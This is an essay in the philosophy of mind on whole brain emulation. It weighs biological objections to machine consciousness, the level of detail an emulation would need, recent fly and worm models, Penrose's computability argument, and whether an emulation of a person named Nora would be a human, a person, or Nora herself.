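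In "Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?" (2025), Block distinguishes the computations a brain performs from the biological mechanisms that carry them out. Most scientific theories of consciousness concern the computations, but Block thinks the mechanisms, such as the electrochemical processes by which neurons work, may be necessary. He points out that a sophisticated computer is a better candidate for consciousness than a simple animal if the computations matter most, but a worse one if the mechanisms do. Nobody has evidence that clearly favours either standard, because in humans the computations and the mechanisms always occur together.

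Seth has tried to explain why life in particular should matter. He thinks the brain constantly predicts the signals it will receive, and that what we perceive is its best guess about their causes. Some of these predictions concern the inside of the body, such as the state of the heart and blood, and serve mainly to regulate it. Seth connects this regulation with emotions, which reflect how well the body is doing by feeling good or bad. He suggests that a basic feeling of being alive may underlie all our other experiences.

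Each neuron also works to stay alive. Like any living cell, it continually rebuilds the materials it is made of and maintains the boundary around them, which biologists call autopoiesis. A computer doesn't make itself in this way. Seth argues that in living things there is no sharp line between what a system does and what it is. If he is right, there may be no organisation that engineers could separate from the tissue and reproduce in a machine. In 2024, the biologist Johannes Jaeger made the related argument that organisms have goals of their own because they must keep producing themselves, whereas programmers supply the goals of a program.

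Seth also makes an argument about energy. A computer uses energy to correct errors, so that a 1 stays a 1 and the same program gives the same result on any machine. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has used the term "mortal computation" for computing without this error correction, which therefore cannot be separated from its particular hardware. Seth thinks brains are so efficient that, if they compute at all, their computations are probably mortal. This is a good reason to doubt that a mind could be moved between machines like a file. It is a weaker reason to doubt emulation, because engineers would model the hardware too, although Seth answers that the model would carry out different computations from the brain.

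Seth's case is weakest where he infers what experience requires from what the brain is for. Brains may well have evolved to keep bodies alive, but an organ can take on a new function and stop performing its original one. Two of the small bones in the human middle ear evolved from parts of the jaw, and they now help us hear without helping us chew. An emulation could also include a model of the body and of the metabolism of every cell. Seth would reply, correctly, that modelled metabolism keeps nothing alive, but we would still need to know why a feeling has to depend on real metabolism.

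### Conscious aliens

Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober argue that we should presume behaviourally sophisticated aliens are conscious, even before we know what they are made of. They call their argument Copernican, after the astronomer who denied that the Earth was at the centre of the universe. The universe is so large that intelligent species have probably evolved elsewhere, and some may have complex societies and hold long conversations about their feelings. If humans were the only conscious species among them, we would be extraordinarily lucky, and Schwitzgebel and Pober think we should not assume that we are so special without evidence.

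Someone might answer that luck is not needed, because only conscious beings can wonder why they are conscious. This weakens the argument but gives no reason to think that our own chemistry is special. The argument therefore still counts against anyone who says that experience requires human neurons, or the particular neurotransmitters that animals on Earth use. It is much weaker against Seth, who says that life need not be based on carbon. He could agree that evolved aliens were conscious, since they would presumably be alive.

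Schwitzgebel and Pober do not extend the presumption to every machine. If engineers design a robot to imitate the outward signs of consciousness, those signs are poor evidence of it, because the engineers' intention to imitate can explain them. The same applies to a program that learns to write like a woman from her diary. As with the screams of Block's Chinese system, this is less of a problem for an emulation, because its designers would copy the mechanism behind the behaviour. But they would choose what to copy, and if Block or Seth is right, they would leave out what matters for consciousness. The Copernican argument therefore makes it more likely that minds can exist in various materials, but it does not show that a computer is one of them.

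Searle comes close to deserving Dennett's charge of relying on "wonder tissue", because he never said which causal powers produce understanding, though he expected scientists to discover them. Seth largely escapes the charge. He denies relying on "neo-vitalistic magic" and names features that biologists can study, such as metabolism and the way cells rebuild themselves. He cannot yet explain why any of these features would make a system feel something. Functionalists cannot explain why organisation would do so either, so this gap does not favour them.

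## How exact the emulation must be, and whether it can be computed

Premise 4 of the emulation argument is that a brain's causal organisation can be captured at some level of detail that a computer can compute. This would be false if the organisation depended on more molecular detail than any computer could track, or if brains did something that computers cannot calculate. Even if the premise is true, engineers have to find out which details matter before they can copy them, and nobody has yet done this for a worm.

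### Eleven levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, list eleven levels of detail at which someone could model a brain, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions between molecules. For most levels, they also estimate how many operations per second a computer would need to emulate a human brain at normal speed.

| Level | What the model keeps track of | Operations per second |
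|---|---|---|
| 2 | Brain regions and the connections between them | No estimate |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | Spikes of individual neurons and the changing states of synapses | 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | Also ion channels, currents and voltages in each small part of a neuron | 10²² |
| 6 | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ |
| 7 | Also concentrations of proteins, and which genes are active | 10²⁶ |
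| 10 | Also the positions of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

The figure for level 4 comes from about 10¹⁵ connections, each updated a thousand times a second. The fastest supercomputers passed 10¹⁸ operations per second in 2022, so in theory one of them could run a level 4 model in real time. It would need almost three hours to simulate one second at level 5 and about four months at level 6. At level 10, one second would take more than twenty million times the age of the universe. These estimates are based only on processing speed. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the main hardware problems for models of mammal brains are now memory and the rate at which processors can exchange data.

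*Is the mind a program?* distinguishes the claim that some simulation of a brain would be conscious from the more practical claim that a computer on Earth could run one at normal speed and have the same experience as that brain. It argues only against the practical claim. Premise 4 does not require normal speed, so a slow emulation would still count. But if level 10 turned out to be necessary, nobody could ever run a human emulation for even a second, and the premise would be true only of imaginary computers.

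Sandberg and Bostrom asked the experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford which level an emulation would need. Most chose levels 4 to 6. Two thought a coarser model might be enough, and two thought early emulations might need level 8 or 9. This was an informal poll of people interested enough in brain emulation to attend, so it is weak evidence.

The answer depends on whether the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. An engineer can predict what a pocket calculator will display without tracking its electrons, because small differences in the currents don't affect which digits the chip stores. Turbulent water lacks this separation. Tiny eddies alter large ones, so nobody can predict the flow exactly without calculating both. If a brain resembles the calculator at some scale, an emulation can ignore everything smaller. Stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision,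 which is a reason to go at least as far as level 4, but it doesn't show that single molecules matter too.

*Is the mind a program?* argues that brains probably have no clean separation between software and hardware. Engineers keep the two separate so that the same program can run on many machines. That benefit doesn't apply to a brain, which only ever has to run one mind, and keeping the two apart takes energy. New functions also evolve out of whatever is already there. ATP, for example, supplies cells with energy, but non-neuronal cells also use it to signal to one another. Outside cells it breaks down into adenosine, which makes neurons fire less and people feel sleepy. A model that tracked only spikes would leave out these chemical processes.

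Readers of the essay replied that leaving ATP out might only remove a source of error, and that brains have enough redundancy to tolerate a few wrong spikes. They said a critic who claims that a mechanism makes emulation infeasible must show that it plays a major role and that it would take a lot of computation to model. This seems right. Sleepiness builds up over hours, so a model could probably represent it with a slowly changing average instead of following each molecule. The essay's general argument is still a good reason to expect that level 4 alone will not be enough.

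### What a connectome leaves out

Even a complete connectome doesn't show everything about how neurons affect one another. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that electron microscopes reveal little about which neurotransmitter a cell releases, which receptors the next cell has, or where the ion channels are. Many synapses also become weaker or stronger for a fraction of a second after a burst of spikes, and Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a model needs one to three extra numbers per synapse to represent this.

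Other chemicals, called neuromodulators, act on whole groups of neurons. Serotonin and dopamine are examples. Neuromodulators can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts, or silence an entire circuit. Mandelbaum reports in *Everything and More* that they affect every neuron and synapse in the worm *C. elegans*. Drugs can make people fall asleep or hallucinate within minutes, probably without altering the connectome. So a person can have the same wiring diagram whether she is calm, terrified or unconscious.

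Some of these chemicals also travel outside the synapses. Dopamine from a single release may be detectable 0.02 millimetres away, and nitric oxide can spread up to ten times as far. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, pass waves of calcium to one another and can make nearby neurons more or less active. Hormones such as testosterone and cortisol reach the brain through the blood from other parts of the body.

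Most of this would take fairly little computation. Sandberg and Bostrom think that including glia would increase the memory requirement at least tenfold, but glial calcium waves take seconds, so the computer could update them much less often than spikes. The body's chemistry involves perhaps 2,500 compounds, and most of their concentrations also change slowly. They think an emulation would very likely need to include as yet undiscovered neuromodulators and ion channels, but they expect these to cause only minor problems once identified.

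Getting the data is much harder. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues found that researchers could track neuromodulators only sparsely, and that no method had recorded every spike from at least 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain. Even a complete recording might not be enough, because different sets of connection strengths can produce the same activity. To tell them apart, researchers have to switch particular neurons on or off and see how the others respond. They cannot do this to a brain they have already sliced, so for large brains they would have to learn to infer a neuron's function from its appearance and the molecules it contains.

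### Mandelbaum's dilemma

Many functionalists assume that the connectome captures the organisation that matters to a mind. Mandelbaum argues in *Everything and More* that it leaves out neuromodulators and hormones, which change people's moods and motives. Mandelbaum concludes that functionalists must either say that the relevant organisation lies below the level of the neuron, perhaps far below it, or concede that consciousness depends on biology and that functionalism is not true of the whole mind.

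A functionalist can hold that an emulation must copy detail below the level of the neuron, but emulation then loses much of its appeal. Its supporters hoped to copy a mind without understanding it, by collecting a manageable amount of data about parts whose behaviour scientists already understood. Copying finer detail requires more data and knowledge. Mandelbaum says that if an emulation had to match its original molecule for molecule, it would be out of reach even in the medium to long term.

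The dilemma is a strong objection to the view that a connectome is enough. It is much weaker against Sandberg and Bostrom, whose levels 5 and 6 already go below the neuron and include modulators. Evidence that serotonin matters is evidence that an emulation must track it, but not that it must track the position of every molecule, because a model of concentrations may predict the neurons' behaviour just as well. Choosing this side of the dilemma therefore makes emulation harder, but not hopeless.

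Block argues for the other side. In an experiment by George Sperling, people briefly saw three rows of four letters and could name only three or four of the twelve. But if a signal after the letters had vanished told them which row to report, they could name three or four letters from that row, whichever it was. Block infers that they consciously saw all the letters but could not report them all. If he is right, one leading functionalist theory is wrong to equate experience with information being available for speech and reasoning. But his argument refutes at most that theory. Experience might consist in some other functional property, such as a pattern of activity in the visual areas, and an emulation could have that too.

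Mandelbaum adds that an emulation without feelings might not do anything. Desires seem to involve feeling a certain way, so a being that felt nothing might have no desires and no reason to act. An emulation of the connectome alone might do nothing, because it would lack the chemistry of motivation. But if the emulation included that chemistry, its simulated motor neurons would fire when the original's would have, and it would reach for a glass of water whether or not it felt thirsty. Whether it wanted the water depends on whether premise 2 is true, that organisation and not material makes a mind.

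### Brains that fall silent

An emulation made from a dead brain would not include what the neurons were doing when the brain stopped. If a person's memories existed only as ongoing electrical activity, no scan of preserved tissue could capture them.

Surgery provides good evidence that most memories do not exist only in this way. To repair the main artery leaving the heart, surgeons sometimes cool a patient to around 18 degrees Celsius, until electrodes on the scalp detect no brain activity, and then stop the blood circulation. They may have about half an hour to operate before they warm the patient. Some patients suffer brain damage, but many wake up with their memories and personalities intact. In 2009 John Elefteriades and colleagues at Yale reported that patients with mentally demanding jobs kept their abilities after this procedure. Sandberg and Bostrom cite people who recovered after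 nearly drowning in cold water, and they expect an emulation to lose only its memories of the time just before the scan.

These cases show that the emulators don't need to record the brain's last spikes, but not that recording the wiring is enough, since cooling also preserves the proteins and other molecules at each synapse.

Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists and published the results in 2025. About 70 per cent agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in the pattern of connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses. But respondents disagreed about which physical features were critical. The median respondent gave a probability of about 40 per cent that any long-term memories could be extracted from a static snapshot of a brain's structure, and the same probability that an emulation could in theory be made from a preserved brain.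 The median dates for successful emulations were about 2045 for *C. elegans*, 2065 for mice and 2125 for humans. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom expected computers to be powerful enough for a human emulation by mid-century if level 5 sufficed. The survey's later date makes sense if a lack of data is a bigger obstacle than a lack of computing power.

### Worms, flies and a very rough human brain

No one has fully emulated any animal. The worm *C. elegans* should be the easiest case, since an adult has only 302 neurons and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. Modellers have reproduced some of the worm's behaviours in simulated bodies, but not all of them.

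In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues at Princeton showed one reason the wiring diagram is not enough. They used light to activate the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from what a model based on the wiring predicted. Some passed between neurons with no direct connection, through chemicals released outside the synapses. Their atlas of measured signals also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring did. This supports Mandelbaum's objection to relying on the connectome, but it also shows that researchers can measure what the connectome omits.

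The adult fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of it based on its connectome, the map of connections between its neurons. Each model neuron adds up the signals it receives and fires if the total gets high enough. The total gradually fades if no more signals arrive. The model ignores the shapes of the cells and most of their chemistry. But when the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed, and experiments on real flies confirmed many of the model's predictions. So researchers can learn a good deal about function from wiring, at least for simple reactions to taste and touch.

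Shiu also co-wrote the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues and is on the team at Eon Systems, a company that hopes to emulate human brains. In March 2026 Eon released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae and then ate. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim to have connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

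Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the system works. It repeats four steps.

1. Something happens to the virtual body, such as a leg touching sugar, and the software activates the matching sensory neurons in the 2024 brain model.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The software reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and translates it into instructions such as "turn" or "groom".
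4. Controllers that engineers had already trained to imitate real flies move the joints.

The movement then changes what the fly senses, and the process begins again.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objects that the brain model contributes very little to the virtual fly's behavior. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn commands into coordinated leg movements, and Eon left them all out. The virtual body could already walk, so a short script that made it groom when dusty, eat when it tasted sugar and otherwise walk forward would have produced much the same video. The paper also asks whether the model reproduced known features of a fly's brain activity, such as the bump of activity that tracks which way the fly is facing. Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, said he had advised the company not to declare an upload without very good evidence (Mindplex's *So has a fruit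 fly been uploaded?*).

Eon Systems admits most of this. It says that it chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, that the activity in the visual system is currently somewhat "decorative", and that the model largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. Andregg told a reporter that uploading comes in degrees. His critics replied that by this definition the 2024 model was already a partial upload, as was any other model that used a connectome. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, called for researchers to agree on standards of success. The critics seem right about the demonstration. It is useful engineering, but the video would be good evidence of an emulation only if producing it required a system organised like a fly's brain.

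More neurons do not make a model more faithful. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by another of the 2025 report's authors, describes a 2024 simulation by researchers at Fudan University in China that had as many neurons as a human brain. It used 14,000 graphics processors and ran at 1/120th of normal speed for about five minutes of simulated time. But the researchers had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and they gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, when a real one has thousands. The essay lists what a brain emulation needs, including a wiring diagram, modulators and the changes that come with learning, and says that no existing model has all of it. The essay's author still thinks many readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer.

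### Whether physics is computable

Even with perfect data, an emulation would fail if brains did something that no computer could calculate. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed, as a principle of physics, that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. He had in mind a quantum computer, but an ordinary computer can do all the same calculations, although some would take impractically long. So if Deutsch is right, an ordinary computer with enough time and memory could calculate what a brain would do, as accurately as anyone wanted.

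Nobody has proved Deutsch's principle, and nobody could by mathematics alone, because it is a claim about which laws nature follows. The laws physicists already use for ordinary matter do seem to satisfy it, so Carroll's argument that we know the laws governing the matter in brains supports premise 4 as well as premise 1.

The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose disagrees. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he argues from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Put simply, the argument is as follows.

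1. Suppose that a mathematician recognises truths of arithmetic by following some program.
2. By Gödel's theorem, if the program never contradicts itself, there is a true statement of arithmetic that it cannot prove.
3. The mathematician can understand Gödel's reasoning and see that this statement is true.
4. So she can recognise a truth that her program cannot, and she was not just following the program.

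Step 3 is the weak point. Gödel's reasoning shows that the statement is true if the program is consistent, meaning that it never contradicts itself. To conclude that the statement is true, the mathematician would have to know that her own program is consistent, and she cannot check this for a program that describes billions of neurons. It may well be inconsistent, since mathematicians make mistakes. Turing answered a similar objection in 1950 by saying that nobody had proved that human minds were free of such limits. Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and that his argument concerns what they can establish beyond doubt. But an emulation only has to do what a real brain does, mistakes included, and no mathematician has done anything that we know a computer could not imitate.

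Penrose concluded that the brain must use a physical process that no computer can calculate. He suggested that superpositions collapse under the influence of gravity, according to laws that physicists have yet to discover. He and Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist, proposed that this collapse happens in microtubules, the protein tubes that help cells keep their shape.

Contact with surrounding particles quickly destroys superpositions. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that superpositions in neurons and microtubules would last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds. A spike takes about a thousandth of a second, so even the longest-lived superposition would be ten billion times too brief to affect one. Hameroff, Scott Hagan and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed a different kind of superposition from the one in the theory. They calculated a lifetime of between 10⁻⁵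 and 10⁻⁴ seconds, and suggested that ordered water around the microtubules might protect a superposition for longer. Without that protection, their superpositions would still be at least ten times too brief to affect a spike, and Sandberg and Bostrom found no evidence that quantum effects play any special role in thought.

Quantum computing in the brain would not by itself refute premise 4. If each of the brain's roughly 10¹⁶ microtubules stored one quantum bit, no ordinary computer could match the brain, but a large enough quantum computer might. The premise would be false only if Penrose were also right that the collapse follows laws no computer can calculate.

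### Rounding errors and noise

A neuron's voltage varies continuously, whereas a digital computer stores numbers to a limited number of digits. The sceptical blogger at The New Atlantis worried that small errors might add up to wildly different behaviour. A simple calculation shows why rounding errors need not matter.

Suppose a neuron's voltage ranges over 100 millivolts and the computer stores it as a 16-bit number, which can take 65,536 values. Neighbouring values are then about 0.0015 millivolts apart, so rounding changes the voltage by at most 0.0008 millivolts. Electrical recordings from brains have background noise of tens of microvolts. If we take this noise to be 20 microvolts (0.02 millivolts), it is 25 times larger than the worst rounding error. Using 32 bits would make the rounding error 65,000 times smaller.

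Errors can grow, though. Suppose any difference in voltage doubles every tenth of a second. After about half a second the rounding error would be as large as the noise, and soon the emulation's neurons would fire at different times from the original's. But if we could start the same living brain twice from exactly the same state, noise would make the two runs differ by 0.02 millivolts almost immediately, and they would drift apart about half a second sooner than the emulation and the original. So the emulation would still be doing something the original might have done.

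Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, thinks Sandberg and Bostrom underestimate the importance of noise and analogue computation, and argues that a copy of a particular person's mind would diverge from the original over time. It surely would, but the emulation argument requires only that the copy be a human mind, not that it keep matching the original. If the noise does something useful, such as helping neurons detect faint signals, programmers can add random numbers of the right size. In theory, an analogue device with infinitely precise voltages could calculate things that no digital computer can, but noise prevents a brain's voltages from being that precise.

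Leaving out a mechanism is more dangerous than rounding. Rounding errors are as likely to be too high as too low, so many of them cancel out, but a missing chemical might push millions of neurons in the same direction. One reader commenting on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* gave the example of LSD. A tenth of a milligram can transform a person's experience, and a mistake of that kind in a model might do the same. Another reader answered that LSD visibly changes the behaviour of small groups of neurons in a dish, so researchers could catch such a mistake by comparing small parts of the emulation with living tissue. That would work for mechanisms that show up in small samples, but it might miss one that matters only in a whole brain or under rare conditions.

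### The body and its surroundings

An emulation with a virtual body would also need a virtual world. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing one for all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations per second, less than a thousandth of what emulating the brain at level 4 would take. The figure is this low partly because people overlook quite large distortions. When they aren't paying attention, they may not notice that an object's length has changed by 20 per cent.

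An emulation of the whole nervous system would include the spinal cord, whose roughly 13.5 million neurons would add little to the computation required. The spinal cord stores some of what a person learns about moving, so an emulated brain with somebody else's spinal cord might need months of practice before it could walk. But it would still have the same mind, as a person does after a spinal injury.

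More of an animal's behaviour may depend on the body than a brain map suggests. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* reports on a map of the fly's entire nervous system, published in June 2026. The map shows many local circuits working together to coordinate behaviour, which challenges the idea that the brain controls it centrally. This makes it harder to treat the rest of the nervous system as a set of cables, as Eon more or less did, but the map also shows engineers what they would need to add.

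Some philosophers hold that the body is part of the mind, not just a source of signals for it. Mandelbaum, who is otherwise sceptical about emulation, regards this as a minor obstacle. Anyone who could copy a whole brain could surely also give it senses, limbs and things to handle. People with locked-in syndrome show that someone can think clearly while able to move little more than her eyes, though her brain still receives signals from her body.

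Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, sort theories of consciousness by the kind of organisation each treats as critical. This may be the organisation of the brain's computations, of its internal causes, of the whole organism, or of the organism together with its environment. If a theory of one of the last two kinds is true, an emulated brain on its own would lack part of what consciousness requires, however exact it was. Engineers could try to supply the rest by emulating the organs and their chemistry as well. Seth's objection to modelled metabolism would still apply, but it doesn't count against premise 4, because it would hold even if a computer could calculate every detail of the body perfectly.

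## Whether the emulation would be a human, a person or the same person

Suppose that premises 1 to 4 are true, and that researchers can scan a brain in full detail without harming it, which nobody can do today. Nora Whelan, a teacher, falls asleep in their scanner one evening. The next morning she goes home, and the researchers start her emulation on a computer across town, with a virtual body in a virtual house. The emulation remembers lying down in the scanner, worries about a pupil who has stopped coming to school, and says its name is Nora.

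According to premise 5, whatever has a complete human mind is a human. When people ask whether the emulation would be human, they may be asking whether it is

- a living organism of the species *Homo sapiens*;
- a person, which John Locke defined in the 1690s as a thinking being that can reason, reflect and consider itself as the same thing at different times and places;
- a being with a human kind of mind, with our sorts of emotions, memories and ways of perceiving; or
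- a particular individual, in this case Nora.

Locke distinguished persons from human organisms with the example of a parrot that could reason and talk. He thought nobody would call it a man, but people would call a creature with a human shape a man even if it never had more reason than an ordinary parrot. The table adds a woman in a permanent vegetative state, whose body is alive but whose mental capacities are gone.

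| | Nora | Her emulation | Woman in a vegetative state | Locke's parrot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organism of our species | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Person | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Human kind of mind | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nora | Yes | Apparently not | No | No |

If "a human" means an organism of our species, premise 5 is false, because running a mind on a computer could not make the computer an organism. If it means a being with a human kind of mind, the premise is true but trivial. If it means a person, the premise is true, but the parrot would also count as a human, so "person" is the better word. Olson says in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* that someone engineers created in a computer might be "psychologically human, but not biologically", which seems the most accurate description of Nora's emulation.

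### Whether we are animals

A critic might answer that being an organism is the most basic fact about us, so an emulation would differ from us in what matters most. The philosopher Eric Olson defends animalism, the view that each of us is an animal. We can apply his argument from *An Argument for Animalism* (2003) to Nora as she sits at home.

1. There is a human animal in Nora's chair.
2. That animal is thinking.
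3. Nora is the only thinking being in the chair.

So Nora is that animal. Rejecting premise 1 means denying that there are human animals. Rejecting premise 2 means saying that human animals can't think, even though dogs presumably can. Rejecting premise 3 means accepting that two beings are thinking in the same chair, which makes it hard to see how Nora could know which one she is.

If Nora is an animal, no program could be Nora. Olson thinks an animal cannot be even partly inorganic. On his view, when a surgeon replaces someone's leg with a metal one, the animal gets smaller and has something attached to it. By the same reasoning, a surgeon who replaced Nora's neurons with chips would be gradually removing her brain, even if she went on talking normally.

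But animalism is a claim about us, not about every possible person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animalism* (2014), Olson compares "person" to "locomotor", a word for anything that can move under its own power, such as a slug or a missile. Similarly, a person is anything that can think in certain ways, which might include a machine. So an animalist can accept that the emulation is a person with a human kind of mind, as long as she denies that any of us could become an emulation.

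Most of Olson's opponents think a person continues to exist through psychological continuity, meaning that her later memories, beliefs and character depend in the right way on her earlier ones. Locke imagined a prince's consciousness entering a cobbler's body, and thought everyone would agree that the result was the same person as the prince but not the same man. In a modern version, surgeons move Nora's cerebrum, the large upper part of her brain, into another woman's empty skull. The woman who wakes up remembers Nora's pupils and believes she is Nora. Olson accepts that most people would say Nora had moved, while the animal stayed behind with an empty head. If they are right, Nora and the animal were never the same thing.

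Sydney Shoemaker uses functionalism to reject premise 2 of Olson's argument. He says that the effects that help define a mental state must occur in the being that has the state. If Nora decides before the operation to phone her sister, the woman who receives her cerebrum will make the call. So the thinker must have moved with the cerebrum, and since the animal did not move with it, the animal was never the thinker. This position is consistent, but it implies that no animal can think. Lynne Rudder Baker gives Olson a less drastic reply, that an animal constitutes a person as a piece of marble constitutes a statue, and that the animal can think of itself as "I" only because it constitutes a person.

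The transplant gives less support than it might seem to for the idea that a person could survive uploading, because it moves living tissue from one head to another and a scan moves no tissue. Someone who thinks that Nora goes wherever her cerebrum goes can consistently deny that a scan could move her.

### Thoughts that depend on the past

If a person's thoughts depend partly on her history, an emulation with the same organisation as Nora's brain might still lack some of her thoughts. In "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987), the philosopher Donald Davidson imagines that lightning destroys his body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a nearby dead tree into a physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson claims that Swampman cannot recognise the friends, because he has never met them, and that he doesn't mean anything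 by "house", because he never learned the word.

Ruth Millikan had reached a similar conclusion in 1984 from a theory of biological function. She holds that a heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, and this helps explain why animals still have hearts. A lump of tissue that came together by accident would not have this function, even if it pumped blood. Millikan explains beliefs and desires by the functions of the mechanisms that produce and use them, so she concludes that an accidental double of a person would have no beliefs or desires.

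In Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, a different liquid fills the rivers, but the people there still have beliefs. The thought experiment therefore supports only the more modest claim that what someone thinks depends partly on things outside her. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 58 per cent accepted or leaned towards this view, called externalism.

Many people find it hard to believe that Swampman has no thoughts, since he would give a lost driver correct directions and complain if he stubbed his toe. A functionalist can reply that history explains how a mind came to have its organisation, but only the organisation makes it a mind. Even if Davidson and Millikan are right that Swampman has no thoughts, their arguments don't show that he feels no pain.

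An emulation made from a living brain avoids most of the problem, because its match with Nora is not a coincidence. It has a memory of her sister because Nora has one, and Nora has one because she met her sister. Similarly, a photocopy of a letter about the sister is also about her, whereas marks that the wind happened to make in the sand are not. Millikan's theory allows copies to inherit functions from their originals, so it seems much more favorable to Nora's emulation than to Swampman.

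Some differences would remain. When the emulation thinks "I have taught for 25 years", the thought is false unless the emulation is Nora. If it lived for decades among virtual trees, its word "tree" might also gradually come to refer to those, just as an emigrant's word "water" might come to refer to the liquid on Twin Earth.

Whether something is biologically human may also depend on its history. Many biologists classify organisms by descent. By that standard, Swampman is not a member of *Homo sapiens* because he has no ancestors, even though every cell in his body looks human.

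### Whether the emulation would be Nora

The emulation does not seem to be Nora, because Nora is at home. Many people feel less sure if she died during the scan. But the researchers could run two emulations from the same scan, and each would have an equally good claim to be her. If both were Nora, they would be the same emulation, which is false. Olson calls this the branching problem. He adds that running one emulation involves exactly the same process as running each of the two, so it is hard to see why a single emulation would be Nora if neither of the two is.

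The usual reply is that psychological continuity preserves a person only if it does not branch. Olson objects that a second emulation has no effect on the first, so its existence shouldn't determine whether Nora survives as the first. The rule also implies that Nora ceased to exist during her harmless scan, because two beings were psychologically continuous with her afterwards and so neither is Nora. For all we know, Martians might be scanning and replacing us in this way right now. A defender could say that the one who keeps the original body is always Nora, but then bodily continuity matters, and uploading was supposed to let people do without it.

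Olson raises a further difficulty by imagining two Wittgenstein societies that each own a scan of the philosopher's brain. The Austrians want to bring him back to life, while the British want only a replica to question, because they think he has suffered enough for philosophy. Both societies would have to follow exactly the same steps, so it is unclear what could make one result Wittgenstein himself and the other a copy.

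In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit answered that identity is not what matters. He imagined a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds two replicas elsewhere. Parfit thought the traveller would not be either replica, but should regard the outcome as about as good as ordinary survival because each replica would continue his mental life. In a case closer to Nora's, the machine leaves the traveller alive but damages his heart, so that he will die within days while his replica lives on. Parfit thought this was also about as good as surviving.

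Few people could feel that way, and Olson uses a thought experiment to show this. Before the scan, kidnappers tell Nora that they will torture either the woman who wakes in the scanner or the emulation, and she must choose which. If psychological continuity is what matters, a completely selfish Nora should not care. Olson is sure that he would care a great deal and would have the emulation tortured, though he admits that his reaction may be mistaken. It might be, because people's memories and plans have always continued in the same body, so nobody has practice in separating the two. Still, most people would need a very good argument to stop worrying about the woman in the scanner.

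David Lewis kept the idea that identity matters by changing how we count people. On his view, a person is a whole series of stages spread over time, and two people can share their early stages as two railway lines share a stretch of track. If Nora's life branches at the scan, there were already two people before it. Both could survive the scan, so no one has to be identical to two people. But this means that counting Nora as one person before the scan would have been a mistake.

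Some enthusiasts for uploading say that a person is a pattern. This also removes the problem, since one pattern can exist in two computers, as *Moby-Dick* exists in many volumes. Goldwater (2021) argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading is possible only if a mind is such an abstract object. Olson replies that patterns do not change. Chairs arranged in a square can be rearranged in a circle, but the square pattern itself never becomes circular. Nora changes when she falls asleep and wakes up, so she is at most something that has a pattern.

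Functionalists don't have to say that Nora is a pattern. Their theory concerns what makes something a mind of a certain kind, and two things can be of the same kind without being the same thing. Two coins from one mint are both genuine, but spending one leaves the other in your pocket. Similarly, an emulation could be a human mind without being the person it was copied from. The emulation argument depends only on the mind being human, but people who hope to escape death by uploading must also assume that the emulation would be them.

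In his 2010 essay on uploading, Chalmers gave one argument that a person would not survive uploading and another that he could. The first starts with a scan that leaves the original person alive, in which case the upload is not that person. It seems that destroying the original could not make the upload any more him than it was before, so he does not survive destructive uploading either. In the second argument, engineers replace one per cent of a person's brain each month for a hundred months. It is hard to believe that any one month's work would kill him. If none does, he survives the whole process, and perhaps would still survive if the engineers worked much faster. Chalmers did not claim to have settled the question, but he thought gradual replacement was the safer way to upload. Olson accepts that it avoids the worst of the branching problem, but doubts that anyone could explain why gradual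 uploading works if sudden uploading does not.

Bamford and Danaher argue that identity depends partly on whether other people recognise the copy as the same person. They cite the Dalai Lama, whom Tibetan Buddhists accept as the same person in successive bodies. Recognition could determine who inherits Nora's house, but it is harder to believe that her survival depends on other people's agreement.

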